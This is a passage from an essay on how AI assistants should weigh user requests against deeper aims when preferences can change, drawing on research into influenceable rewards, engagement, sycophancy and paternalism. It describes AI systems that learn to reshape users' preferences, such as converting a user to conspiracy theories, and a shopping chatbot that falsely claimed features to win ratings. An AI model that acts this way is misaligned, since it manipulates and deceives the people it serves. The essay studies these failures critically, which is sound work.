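Seeking friends comes out far ahead by Ben's original values, slightly ahead by his values at each moment, and behind by his final values. All three rows describe the same ten weeks, so learning more about those weeks wouldn't settle which row to use.

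The bottom row scores each plan by the values Ben would hold at the end of it, so the two scores are based on different values. If Ben judged both plans by the values he would hold after using the chatbot, he would score the friends at only 28 and appear to prefer the chatbot overwhelmingly.

Original Ben has a claim to decide because the chatbot hasn't influenced him yet. But earlier selves can be badly wrong, as Vasanti's was, and few fifty-year-olds would want to live by what they wanted at twenty. Final Ben has more experience with chatbots. But if we always deferred to him, any influence would be acceptable as long as it was thorough enough to make him approve of it.

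Judging each week by the values Ben holds that week can reward changing him, even though the standard seems fair because he is the one living through it. Once his values have shifted, the chatbot gives him 7 a week, while seeking friends gives him an average of 5.6. Over twelve weeks at the same rates, the chatbot scores 68 and seeking friends scores 67.2, so the ranking flips only because we counted more weeks.

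A fourth standard is what Ben would endorse on reflection. He could take a month away from the chatbot, look at how he had spent his time, and say which ten weeks he would rather have had. Some philosophers go further and ask what he would want if he were perfectly informed and impartial, but nobody can put him in that position. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) add in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that the choice of ideal conditions depends on people's preferences about their own preferences. Some people feel that their true wants emerge at emotional moments, and they might not accept a judgement they made when calm. So Ben should have some say in what counts as good reflection.

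Finally, we could use a list of goods that make a life better whether or not the person wants them. If friendship is on the list and chatbot company isn't, Ben gets seven good weeks by looking for friends and none from the chatbot. No chatbot can alter this result by changing what he wants. But somebody has to write the list, and Khader warns that outsiders may blame a person's psychology for what is really a lack of options, overlook a trade-off the person has made, or fail to recognise flourishing in an unfamiliar culture or class. An outsider could easily make the last mistake about Celeste, who is happy not to pick up her chatbot boyfriend's socks.

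### Choosing for someone who will change

Ben also has to decide before he knows how he will feel in ten weeks. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, review what philosophers have said about such choices. Derek Parfit doubted that people could judge their lives from outside time, because they always judge from some particular moment. Under what he called the present-aim theory, Ben should act on his present aims and give no special weight to future ones, so he should look for friends. Under the self-interest theory, he should do what will be best for him in the long run, even if he wants something else now. But Ben now and Ben in ten weeks disagree about what is best, so the theory needs a further account of what is best for him.

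Richard Pettigrew proposes that people take a weighted average of what their different selves value. In a simple version, Ben would decide how much weight to give his original values and his changed values, then score both plans. With equal weights, the friends score 42 and the chatbot 50. The friends score higher only if his original values get more than about 62% of the weight.

This makes the disagreement precise, but Ben still has to choose the weights. Carroll and colleagues point out that if he chooses them again at every step, he may keep abandoning his own plans. The sums also assume that both selves use the same scale. If the later Ben were just more enthusiastic about everything, his larger numbers would count for more than they should.

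Other philosophers have proposed tests for the person doing the influencing. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge, a gentle push that leaves people free to choose, is legitimate if the people nudged judge afterwards that they are better off. Ben's ten weeks with the chatbot pass that test. Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person may approve of having been manipulated, and instead requires that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. The ten weeks fail this test, because the original Ben would have scored them at 30 against 56.

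Pettigrew's test gives better protection, but it would also rule out some good changes. A bigot would be appalled at the prospect of coming to think better of the neighbours, but might be glad of the change afterwards. Jane's case is a milder problem for the test because, like Callard's aspirants, she is trying to come to value something new. She can approve of the change in advance, but without fully grasping what she is approving.

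### Why choosing a better objective doesn't solve the problem

Carroll and colleagues asked which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should satisfy. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

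Developers normally score a system's actions by one fixed standard. Carroll and colleagues let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The designer must then choose which state of mind to use when scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action scores best under every state of mind the person could reach.

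For example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. One exposure turns him into a believer, who scores conspiracy theories at 100. Over three steps, leaving him alone totals 30, while showing him the theories gives −100, then 100 twice, for a total of 100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's scores at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

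Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two states of mind and a one-way change between them. If the system can get a higher average reward per step after the change than is possible without it, then over a long enough period the best policy is to change the person. Ben's case fits this result, since 7 a week after the change is more than 5.6 without it.

They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

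| Whose preferences the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is fine if the person ends up approving |
| The person's at the start | The system can hold the person to old preferences, or make them miserable pursuing an old ambition |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help the person develop better ones, and may still influence them badly |
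| The person's at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| The person's now, looking only one step ahead | The system is less capable, and may still influence the person |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still push the person away from it |
| All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only thing they all accept |

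A system that looks only one step ahead can still manipulate people, because clickbait works in one step and the system can't take account of the trust it will lose later. Keeping to a person's initial preferences isn't safe either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only that ambition would push him into writing poetry and keep him at it, however unhappy he became.

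The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. Among the options that pass, it ranks highest those for which no alternative is better for every self. It does allow some help for Ben. Suppose he looks for friends and uses the chatbot only in the three weeks when he would otherwise be alone, and that three weeks are too few to change his values. By his original values, this plan scores 65, compared with 56 for having no chatbot. By the values he would have after four weeks of use, it scores 49, compared with 28, so the plan is better by both sets of values. This works only because he would otherwise spend those weeks alone. When the chatbot would take a week he could spend with friends, using it is better by one set of values and worse by the other, and under this objective the system should not intervene.

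Another of their examples shows why a better formula is unlikely to help. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is up and energised, she wishes it would always nudge her, even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana's case the same scores as Bob's, yet many people would side with the energised Diana and against the converted Bob. A rule based only on the scores would have to treat the two alike.

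They differ in how the change came about and what the preference changed to, and the scores measure neither. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about people whose moral judgements drift over time. If they are working out what they think, a system should follow their later judgements, but it should ignore some other changes. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what caused the drift.

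Carroll and colleagues see some reason for hope. People manage to help friends and children who are changing, even though they have no theory of which self's preferences to serve, and an AI system might learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs.

### Limits on influence, and who sets the baseline

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will change what people want, and propose five conditions on how the systems may do so. A system could pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only in ways that met all five conditions.

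The condition they call inner coherence limits how much conflict a system may create between someone's passing wants and their deeper commitments. If Ben went on believing that friendship mattered most while never feeling like seeing anyone, the conflict would add up week by week until it passed the limit. Reflective endorsement requires that, at the end of the period, the person not wish things had gone differently in a way that was readily available. Used alone, this condition would have the same weakness as relying on Ben's view at the end, when he is happy with his ten weeks.

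Epistemic integrity forbids a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate when those beliefs shape what they want. A chatbot would violate it by leading Ben to think, wrongly, that his colleagues disliked him. Empowerment applies when a system is unsure what someone really wants. The less sure it is, the more it should protect the person's ability to choose later.

The remaining condition, bounded influence, limits how far a system may move someone's preferences from where they would otherwise have been. At each step, developers would estimate the person's likely preferences with the system and under some baseline, then measure the distance between the two. No single distance may exceed a cap, and their total may not exceed a fixed budget.

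In Ben's case, the baseline is no chatbot, and he would have gone on valuing friends at 8 and the chatbot at 3. After four weeks of use, he values friends at 4 and the chatbot at 7. Each value has moved by 4, so his distance from the baseline is 8. Summed over the remaining six weeks, this comes to 48. If the baseline were a rival chatbot that would have changed him in the same way, the total would be 0.

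The measure also ignores direction. A system that raised the value Ben places on friendship from 4 to 8 would use as much of the budget as one that lowered it from 8 to 4. Because the measure compares average expected preferences, a chatbot equally likely to raise or lower that value by the same amount would appear to have no influence. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far apart the two sets of preferences may be at any step, however slowly they separated.

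Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. They suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, but concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline where existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. Researchers studying social media face the same choice. Carroll and colleagues list studies that compared a platform's recommendations with posts in date order, random recommendations, or no platform at all. Even the month-long ChatGPT trial measured the shift towards AI relative to people who used the chatbot for impersonal topics.

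If developers choose the baseline, they will be tempted to pick one that makes their influence look small, such as whatever competing products do. A regulator would have less to gain, but would have to pick one for millions of people whose lives differ. Ben has the best claim to choose his own, and he could do so before he starts using the chatbot, perhaps by choosing the person he would be if he went to the club every week. His choice would carry less authority if the chatbot had already changed him. Whoever chooses, developers could at least publish the baseline with the results, so that others could see how a different baseline would change them.

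### Signs that something has been lost

Because the cause of a change matters so much, it makes sense to look for signs of how the change came about and what it has done. Regret is the most familiar sign. If Ben spends a month without the chatbot and wishes he had gone to the club, his earlier and later selves agree, which largely removes the disagreement about standards. A lack of regret is weaker evidence, because a change that made him stop caring about friends would also stop him from missing them. Regret can also mislead, since people halfway through a hard evening course often wish they had never enrolled.

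Another sign of a loss is self-deception. Ben might say he stays in because people here are boring, even though he has met only three of them and hasn't been out since March. A friend could test this by pointing it out. If Ben laughs and says he prefers his evenings in anyway, his preference has held up. If he goes quiet and then asks what time the club meets, his preference probably depended on not noticing how little he had to go on.

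Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give this sign. Colburn (2015) holds in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* that satisfying a preference makes our lives go well only if the preference has no covert explanation. Bruckner (2011) replies in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn's earlier argument does not show that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly. Even if Bruckner is right, someone who loses a preference after learning where it came from does not endorse it on reflection.

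A third sign is that the person's options have narrowed, so they couldn't easily go back. Ben's old friends may have stopped inviting him, or Ana may no longer be able to follow a long argument. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that people can lose some control by becoming unable to change their goals. Many good choices, such as marriage and medical school, also narrow people's options, but people usually make them knowing roughly what they are giving up, whereas Ben was only choosing how to spend each evening.

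Last, the change may have bypassed the person's reasons. Ben has a reason to confide in the chatbot more often if he discovers that it is patient, but not if he opens it each evening only because it sends him a message at six. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, worries about this second kind of influence, in which a system arranges the options so that people drift towards one of them. Koralus would rather have AI ask questions that leave people to form their own judgements. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts it as a distortion of someone's values when an AI gives confident moral verdicts that the person adopts uncritically. For example, Ben might ask whether a friend who forgot his birthday is selfish, and stop calling her because the chatbot says yes, even though it based its answer on that one story.

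A change can be good without following from an argument, though, since nobody argues themselves into loving music. Jane's taste changed because listening gave her a reason to want more. Ben hardly saw anybody during the months when his interest in friends fell, so nothing he learned about friendship can explain the change, which is why it looks like erosion.

These signs also help with the Ana of five years from now, who is content and never opens a difficult book. She has no regrets, so we would have to look at the other signs. Suppose a friend reminds her how much she used to enjoy such books, and she agrees to spend a few evenings on one. If she can still follow the argument and it bores her, she has good grounds for preferring other things. If she can't follow it, or finds to her surprise that she wants to know how it ends, her contentment was a poor guide to what she had lost by relying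 on the summaries.

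## What requests, choices and ratings reveal about an aim

A friend who had known Ana for years could notice that she no longer read hard books, but an assistant may know only what she typed, whether she came back, and perhaps whether she pressed a thumbs-up button. Premise 4 is that an assistant can still tell, often enough to act on, when doing what someone asks would not serve their aim. The company that trains the assistant sees millions of conversations, but it too must infer what people want mostly from what they do.

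### When more use means less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses an everyday example to explain how an online platform that only wants to please its users can make them worse off. Suppose you eat almost a whole bowl of crisps at a party. A host who takes this as proof that you love crisps will refill the bowl, but you may have been hoping he would move it. If the bowl had held salad, you would probably have been glad of the refill.

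Their model splits the user in two. An impulsive part reacts to whatever is in front of it, while a reflective part looks ahead, and only benefits to the reflective part count. The user goes through a series of items, such as videos. Each one takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. While the reflective part is interested, an item is worth v on average, and after each item there is a chance q that the interest continues. Once it ends, further items are worth nothing and still cost W. The user would then like to leave, but each time there is a chance p that the impulsive part carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". On average:

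- items used = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both lines, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the rest. If the items are Ben's exchanges with his chatbot, and W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.75, then he wants four exchanges a night.

| Moreishness (p) | Exchanges he wanted | Extra exchanges | Total | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
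| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Above 0.8, Ben expects to be worse off if he opens the app at all, so his use drops from eight exchanges to none. This would explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

A company that saw Ben's use rise from four exchanges to seven might conclude it had improved the chatbot, and it could be right. If it had made the conversations interesting for longer, raising q to 6/7 with no moreishness, he would have wanted all seven exchanges and his benefit would have been 7. The company would see the same seven exchanges whether his benefit was 7 or 1.

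How much people use something can also be misleading when they aren't acting on impulse, if it takes longer and each item is worth less. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have been enough. An assistant that spread one explanation over five replies would have the same effect on Ana.

The model fits Ben's late evenings better than Ana's summary. In it, a person's reflective part correctly predicts what will benefit them, and its values never change. If Ana calmly decides to ask for a summary, then under the model that is what she really wants, even if she has misjudged what it will do to her curiosity. The model also leaves out the possibility that Ben's evenings change how much he values friends. It therefore shows that use is poor evidence of benefit even in the easier case, where people's preferences stay fixed.

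### Alignment myopia

Denton and colleagues argue that ratings have the same weakness as evidence from use, although ratings are supposed to be better evidence because they record what people think. An assistant's benefits, such as a finished draft or some comfort, appear during the conversation, where a rater can reward them. Its harms may build up over months and appear elsewhere, for example when a professional loses expertise or a user loses patience with friends. Training that counts only the benefits will favour whatever produces them. *Position* (2026) adds that this is hard to fix because developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes, and such outcomes are difficult to turn into the steady supply of scores that training requires.

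Denton and colleagues also draw on the history of recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. Platforms first optimised these systems for clicks and likes. When they realised that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests, many switched to longer-term metrics, but these mostly measured whether people kept using the platform.

An experiment on shopping advice supports the argument directly. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the advice, and another on ratings given after a simulation of what the customer would buy and whether it would meet their needs. A language model gave both sets of ratings. Then 200 people used the chatbots to shop for items with particular features, such as a television with 8K resolution.

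| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once people knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to return the item | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received equally good immediate ratings, though the first had learned to exaggerate, for instance by telling customers that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. But Liang and colleagues trained it on immediate approval alone, which commercial developers don't do. Its customers also found out within minutes that it had misled them, while Ana gets no such correction.

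### Whether users punish flattery

One reply to Denton and colleagues is that a useless assistant soon loses its users, so approval can't differ much from usefulness. The best evidence for this comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some discussed it with a more sycophantic one, and some didn't use a chatbot.

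People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again, though this last result was statistically weak. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Even the ordinary chatbot favoured arguments for whatever the user was already inclined to do. But it still brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, probably because it also told them things they hadn't considered.

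Users don't seem to want ever more flattery, but they may not want less of it either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and had about 400 people either discuss policy with it or get its feedback on their emails. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic. Participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the one with no special instructions.

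Both experiments are consistent with the idea that people give an assistant lower ratings when it agrees with them more or less than they are used to. If so, ratings would keep assistants about as agreeable as they are now. People showed a clearer preference for flattery in other experiments, including those in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and the study in which more than half of participants chose the sycophantic chatbot out of three. Those experiments concerned personal matters, where users have no correct answer to check the flattery against.

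Users can mark a conversation down only for harm they notice. *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude had rated, and flagged those in which the assistant might have distorted someone's beliefs, values or actions, for example by writing every message a user sent to a romantic partner. The flagged conversations received more approval than average. Approval was well below average where there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values, often because they said they regretted it. It was above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and most of these users showed no regret. People chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply, so these figures don't show that the distortion caused the approval. But we would expect this pattern if ratings reflect only the harm that people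 recognise.

Punishing flattery would not protect Ana, because her summary contained no flattery. It was a good summary and deserved a high rating from someone who needed one.

### Signals that developers already use

A second reply is that developers look at more than ratings. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about how long people spend in the product than about whether they get done what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

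In the model above, return visits are better evidence than long sessions because the reflective part decides whether to open the app. But Ben returns every evening because he gets lonely again, and he might return less often to a chatbot that helped him make friends. "What you came for" is also ambiguous. It could mean Ana's summary or her understanding of the book, and only the summary is visible when she leaves.

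The sycophantic update of April 2025 shows that other signals help but can fail. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, new data from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The trial before the launch missed the problem because it relied on these ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are mostly short-term signals.

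Adding usage data therefore doesn't correct the short-sightedness that Denton and colleagues describe. The trials on loneliness and learning gave mixed results on whether this short-sightedness does people net harm over the long term.

### Better evidence, and what it costs

An assistant or its developer could look for evidence of the aim in at least five other places.

| Evidence | What it adds | When it misleads | Privacy cost |
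|---|---|---|---|
| What the user says the aim is | It can separate Ana from the editor who sent the same request | The user hasn't worked it out, or says what sounds admirable | Low, since users choose what to say |
| Memory of past conversations | It shows plans that someone keeps postponing | Someone who stops mentioning a plan may have dropped it or achieved it | High: a lasting record that often includes friends and family |
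| A rating some weeks later | The user knows how things turned out | The user's standards have changed too, or only the contented reply | Moderate: the company must link the answer to an old conversation |
| Regret | It compares what happened with what the user would have chosen | The user hasn't noticed the loss, or no longer minds it | Moderate: people must admit to habits they may be ashamed of |
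| What people do after a break | It helps separate convenience from a lasting change | Few people agree to stop, and they may be unusual | High if anyone tracks their lives outside the app |

The easiest way to learn what someone wants is to ask. If Ana writes that she wants to follow the argument herself, the assistant doesn't need to infer her aim. But people's general statements can conflict with their reactions. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, yet their own participants were least satisfied with the most accurate version. The two studies involved different people, so the results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. A company with both kinds of evidence would still have to decide which to believe.

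Memory matters because the same words can mean different things when repeated at different intervals. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, compare a user who refers to depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with a user who does so once a week for ten weeks. The first may be exploring a topic, while the second may be in growing trouble. An assistant that forgets each conversation can't tell that the second user has mentioned these thoughts before. *Who's in Charge?* accepted the same limitation, analysing conversations one at a time to protect privacy, so it usually couldn't show whether people had followed the advice or regretted it later.

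Delayed ratings would have exposed the misleading shopping chatbot. They also capture changes in taste, such as the fading appeal of the warm chatbots in the four-week British trial. But they require waiting, which Liang and colleagues avoided by simulating the outcome. That is easy when the question is whether a television has a certain resolution, but much harder when it is whether Ben will have friends by spring. They acknowledge that complicated, drawn-out situations will need other methods.

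Kleinberg and colleagues suggest measuring regret by asking people how long they want to spend and comparing the answer with how long they actually spend. In the table above, Ben would say four exchanges and use seven, and the company could infer from the three extra exchanges that p is 0.75. But the company shouldn't simply try to minimise this regret, since a person who never opens the app has none.

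A break from AI provides the most direct evidence about changed preferences, as in the trial where people gave it up for two weeks, but those participants were paid. An assistant could more easily learn from breaks that happen anyway. If Ben returns from a week's holiday and mentions that he hardly thought about the chatbot, that gives the assistant useful evidence without anyone having to monitor him.

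Combining sources can reduce errors considerably. In the earlier invented example, an assistant flagged 135 of 1,000 people who asked for a summary, but only 40 of them were in Ana's position. Suppose it then checked those 135 against a second, equally accurate kind of evidence whose errors were independent of the first. It would keep about 32 of the 40 and nine or ten of the other 95, so roughly three-quarters of those still flagged would be correct. But it would miss 18 of the 50 people in Ana's position. Real sources are unlikely to be so independent, because someone who is fooling herself about an aim will both give misleading answers and feel no regret.

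### Measuring changes over months

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to measure such changes routinely. Their paper, which shares two authors with *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, calls for measures of how people change as they use AI, collections of conversations that span long periods, and training methods that use both. They compare three ways of gathering the data. Randomised trials can identify causes, but they are usually short, people drop out, and participants who know they are being recorded may behave differently. Records of ordinary use are more realistic, but they can't separate the assistant's effects from everything else in a person's life, and companies own most of them. Simulated users let researchers study dangerous situations without endangering anyone, but the simulations become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal a problem that is missing from the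 model's training data.

The paper also considers estimating people's scores on psychological questionnaires from what they type. This would spare users from filling in forms, but it would assess their mental state from conversations they may have thought were private. The estimates could also be wrong, since a lonely person may never mention being lonely. The paper recommends methods that withhold or disguise personal data before a company analyses it, and asking for consent repeatedly instead of once at the start.

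They propose using the resulting measures in training as rewards or limits, but that could recreate the original problem. If developers rewarded a model whenever users' messages sounded less lonely, the model might learn to steer conversations away from loneliness. It would be safer to keep some measures, such as a survey about friendships, out of training and use them only to check the results.

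A company can also learn something useful without being able to recognise Ben. If it randomly assigned willing users to one of two versions of a chatbot and found six months later that one group saw less of their friends than the other, it would know that the version mattered on average and could change the design for everyone. The assistant talking to Ben still wouldn't know whether he was affected, so this supports premise 4 more for the company's design decisions than for the assistant's decisions about individuals.

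### People who don't yet know what they want

All these methods assume that the user has an aim to discover. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, study people who don't have one, using shopping as an example. Someone buying their first hiking boots can state a price, but they may need to see several pairs before they know which style they like. They can't have a view on tread depth until someone explains what it does, so asking them more questions about it won't help.

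The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues then tested five AI models on simulated shoppers who started with few preferences and gained more only when the model gave the right kind of help. Each shopper had a target, taken from something a real person had bought or rated highly. No model led shoppers to the target more than 56% of the time in any product category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it was given all the preferences in advance, but only 27.6% of the time through conversation. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but typically offered no explanations. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm what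 shoppers had already said.

Giving two of the models the shoppers' past ratings didn't help, which is a reason not to rely on memory. Describing the example products more fully raised one model's average success from 36% to 46%. Stronger models have come out since, and developers could probably train them to do this. Jane, who can't say which music she wants to love, would likewise get more help from a few recordings, with a word about what to listen for, than from a questionnaire about her tastes.

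But whoever chooses the recordings also influences what Jane comes to want. Unlike her, the simulated shoppers had a fixed target, so a model that talked them into a different sweater got a lower score. If an assistant plays Jane only cheerful, famous pieces and she decides that this is what she likes in classical music, she may be satisfied, and her rating will count as a success.

Ben is at greater risk if he has never had a close friend and asks an assistant what to look for in one. It might suggest somebody who listens, remembers what he says and is there when he needs them, which also describes the chatbot. If Ben adopts that description as his aim, he will later sincerely report that the chatbot meets it. An assistant that then relied on his stated aim would find no mismatch between the aim and his request, because it had helped to shape the aim.

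*Who's in Charge?* argues that people must discover their values for themselves, and that even a well-meaning assistant can disempower someone by supplying its own. But refusing to give examples would not help Jane. Researchers could at least measure the influence of examples by randomly assigning people different ones and asking them a month later what they wanted. If their answers mostly matched the examples they had seen, the assistant would be supplying the aim. Researchers could then show each person the examples the others had seen. Anyone who still preferred their original choice would have more reason to call it their own.

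## How an assistant should weigh the request against the aim

Suppose an assistant has good reason to think that Ana wants to understand the book and that a summary will end her curiosity about it. She has still asked for a summary. Premise 5 requires only that at least one response take her aim into account without wronging her.

### Five policies

The simplest policy is to do what people ask. Ana knows how tired she is, what else she has to read this week and how much she cares about this book, while the assistant may know none of it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's explanation of its published guidance for its models, concedes that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". A mistake about what's good for Ana also affects more people when a company builds it into an assistant than when a friend makes it, because the company misjudges everyone who resembles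 her. OpenAI says it doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because it would then be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people.

This policy doesn't settle what to do when someone has asked for two incompatible things. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and later ordered some, so it can't do everything she asked. The policy also leaves a lot open in ordinary cases. When Ana asks for a summary, the assistant can write one page or five, and can end by recommending a chapter or by implying that nothing is left to read. Ana specified none of this, so whoever trained the assistant has already influenced what she does next.

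A second policy is to serve what the person would endorse on reflection. For example, when a patient asks for sleeping pills, a good doctor knows the aim is to sleep and asks how much coffee the patient drinks. Anthropic applies this test to people's reliance on Claude. But the person hasn't done that reflection yet, so the assistant has to predict the result. If nobody checks its predictions, it could use them to justify almost anything, including refusing to help.

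Instead of predicting what the user wants, an assistant can ask, since the user is the person entitled to say. Ana can answer "Do you want this instead of the book, or to help you read it?" in five seconds. Her answer may be wrong, and Jane might not have one. The question can also influence the user, since Ben may hear a criticism if he's asked whether he'd like to see more people. But an answer has some authority even when it's mistaken. If Ana says she only wants the summary and regrets it next year, she can't reasonably complain that the assistant took her at her word.

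A fourth policy requires some effort by default but lets people switch the requirement off. The assistant might give a hint before a solution, or tell Ana which question a chapter tries to answer before telling her the answer. Many people would choose this in advance but never when the shortcut is in front of them. But the people who need the effort most may be the quickest to switch it off. A developer could make the change take effect only the next day, which would suit people who had chosen the arrangement but infuriate those who hadn't. Schools can use this policy more easily because they have the authority, which a general assistant lacks, to turn the setting on for their pupils.

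The last policy leaves the matter to law and product design. A company that compares versions of its chatbot can change the design without forming an opinion about Ben. A law can restrain every company at once, including those that would lose customers if they acted alone. This policy also spares Ben a machine's questions about his private life. But such rules treat him and the housebound widower alike, and somebody still has to decide how the assistant should respond to Ana's request.

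### Acting for someone's own good

Telling Ana that the second chapter is worth reading in full helps her, as a waiter helps by mentioning that the fish isn't fresh today. She has the same choices as before and knows one more thing. Withholding the summary would be paternalistic, like bringing a salad to someone who ordered chips.

Even mentioning the chapter pushes her slightly, but so does a summary that seems to contain everything worth knowing. A person who opposes all paternalism can still think the assistant should mention the chapter.

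Some paternalism is defensible. If a user is about to kill himself, hardly anyone thinks an assistant should simply do what he asks. The potential loss is enormous and permanent, and he may be in no state to judge. Losing interest in difficult books is a much smaller loss, and Ben can go to the club next week if he misses it tonight.

Condescension is a separate fault, because a remark can insult someone without limiting their freedom. Telling an adult who asks for a summary that reading the whole book would be more rewarding tells them nothing new. In OpenAI's example, someone wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A good reply mentions the heavy regulation and goes on to the plan, without first raising ethical questions the person didn't ask about. Likewise, telling Ana that "chapter two has the argument everything else rests on" is useful to her, and it would be useful to the editor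 too.

That limits the harm when the assistant misreads someone. If it mistakes the editor for a struggling reader but still gives him the summary, he loses two seconds skipping an extra sentence, whereas withholding the summary would make him miss his deadline. Misreadings are worse when the assistant describes people to themselves. If it wrongly tells Ben "you seem to be avoiding your friends", he might resent the remark or believe it.

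Manipulation in the name of well-being is harder to detect. Ben's chatbot could become slightly duller every week until he got bored and went climbing. He might be grateful, but he would have been manipulated without knowing it, and a company able to do this for his benefit could do it for its own. A reasonable test is whether the assistant could tell Ben what it was doing without spoiling the effect. A suggestion would pass this test, but gradual dullness would not. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a related requirement in OpenAI's current guidance that a model answer fully and correctly when users ask how it used what it knows about them. Openness isn't sufficient, since an app can openly badger people to subscribe. There is also little evidence that dullness would do Ben good. In the four-week British trial, people with colder chatbots ended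 up in no better emotional or social health than people with warm ones.

The objection I find most troubling concerns people with no better option. Advice to see friends assumes the person has some. When the widower reads it every evening, it reminds him of what he lost, which the assistant can't replace. An assistant can reduce this risk by suggesting only things available to him, such as the council's visiting scheme, and by offering to help with the form. If it knows of nothing available, it should keep him company and drop the subject. Limiting everyone's hours with the assistant might get Ben out of the house, but it would leave the widower alone for longer.

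### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a question is worth asking when the chance that a deeper aim is at stake, multiplied by the loss the question would avoid, is greater than the burden of asking. If the chance is 0.3 and, in invented units, the loss is 5 and the burden is 1, asking avoids an expected loss of 1.5, so the assistant should ask. The 0.3 is roughly the chance, in the earlier invented example, that a reader the assistant had flagged was really in Ana's position.

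Asking at every turn isn't worthwhile. Over ten turns the burden of the questions adds up to 10, but Ana can avoid the loss only once, so their total benefit is still at most 1.5. If she answers the first question by saying a summary is all she wants, the chance that she wants more might fall to 0.05, and the benefit of a second question would be 0.25. The assistant should then drop the subject until something new comes up, for example if she mentions in March that she can't follow her reading group any more.

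The same calculation can compare asking with the assistant's other options. An action breaks even when the chance that it is needed equals the loss it causes divided by the loss it prevents.

| What the assistant does | Loss avoided if the aim is at stake | Cost to the person | How likely the aim must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the summary and adds a pointer to chapter two | 2 | 0.1 | Above 5% |
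| Asks one question first | 5 | 1 | Above 20% |
| Withholds the summary until she has tried a chapter | 5 | 4 | Above 80% |

Adding a pointer to the real thing prevents less loss than withholding the substitute, because Ana may ignore the pointer. But it is worth adding even on weak evidence, since a person the assistant has misread still gets what they came for, plus one sentence they didn't need. Withholding the substitute would deny that person what they asked for, so the assistant would have to be surer of Ana's aim than it is ever likely to be from one message.

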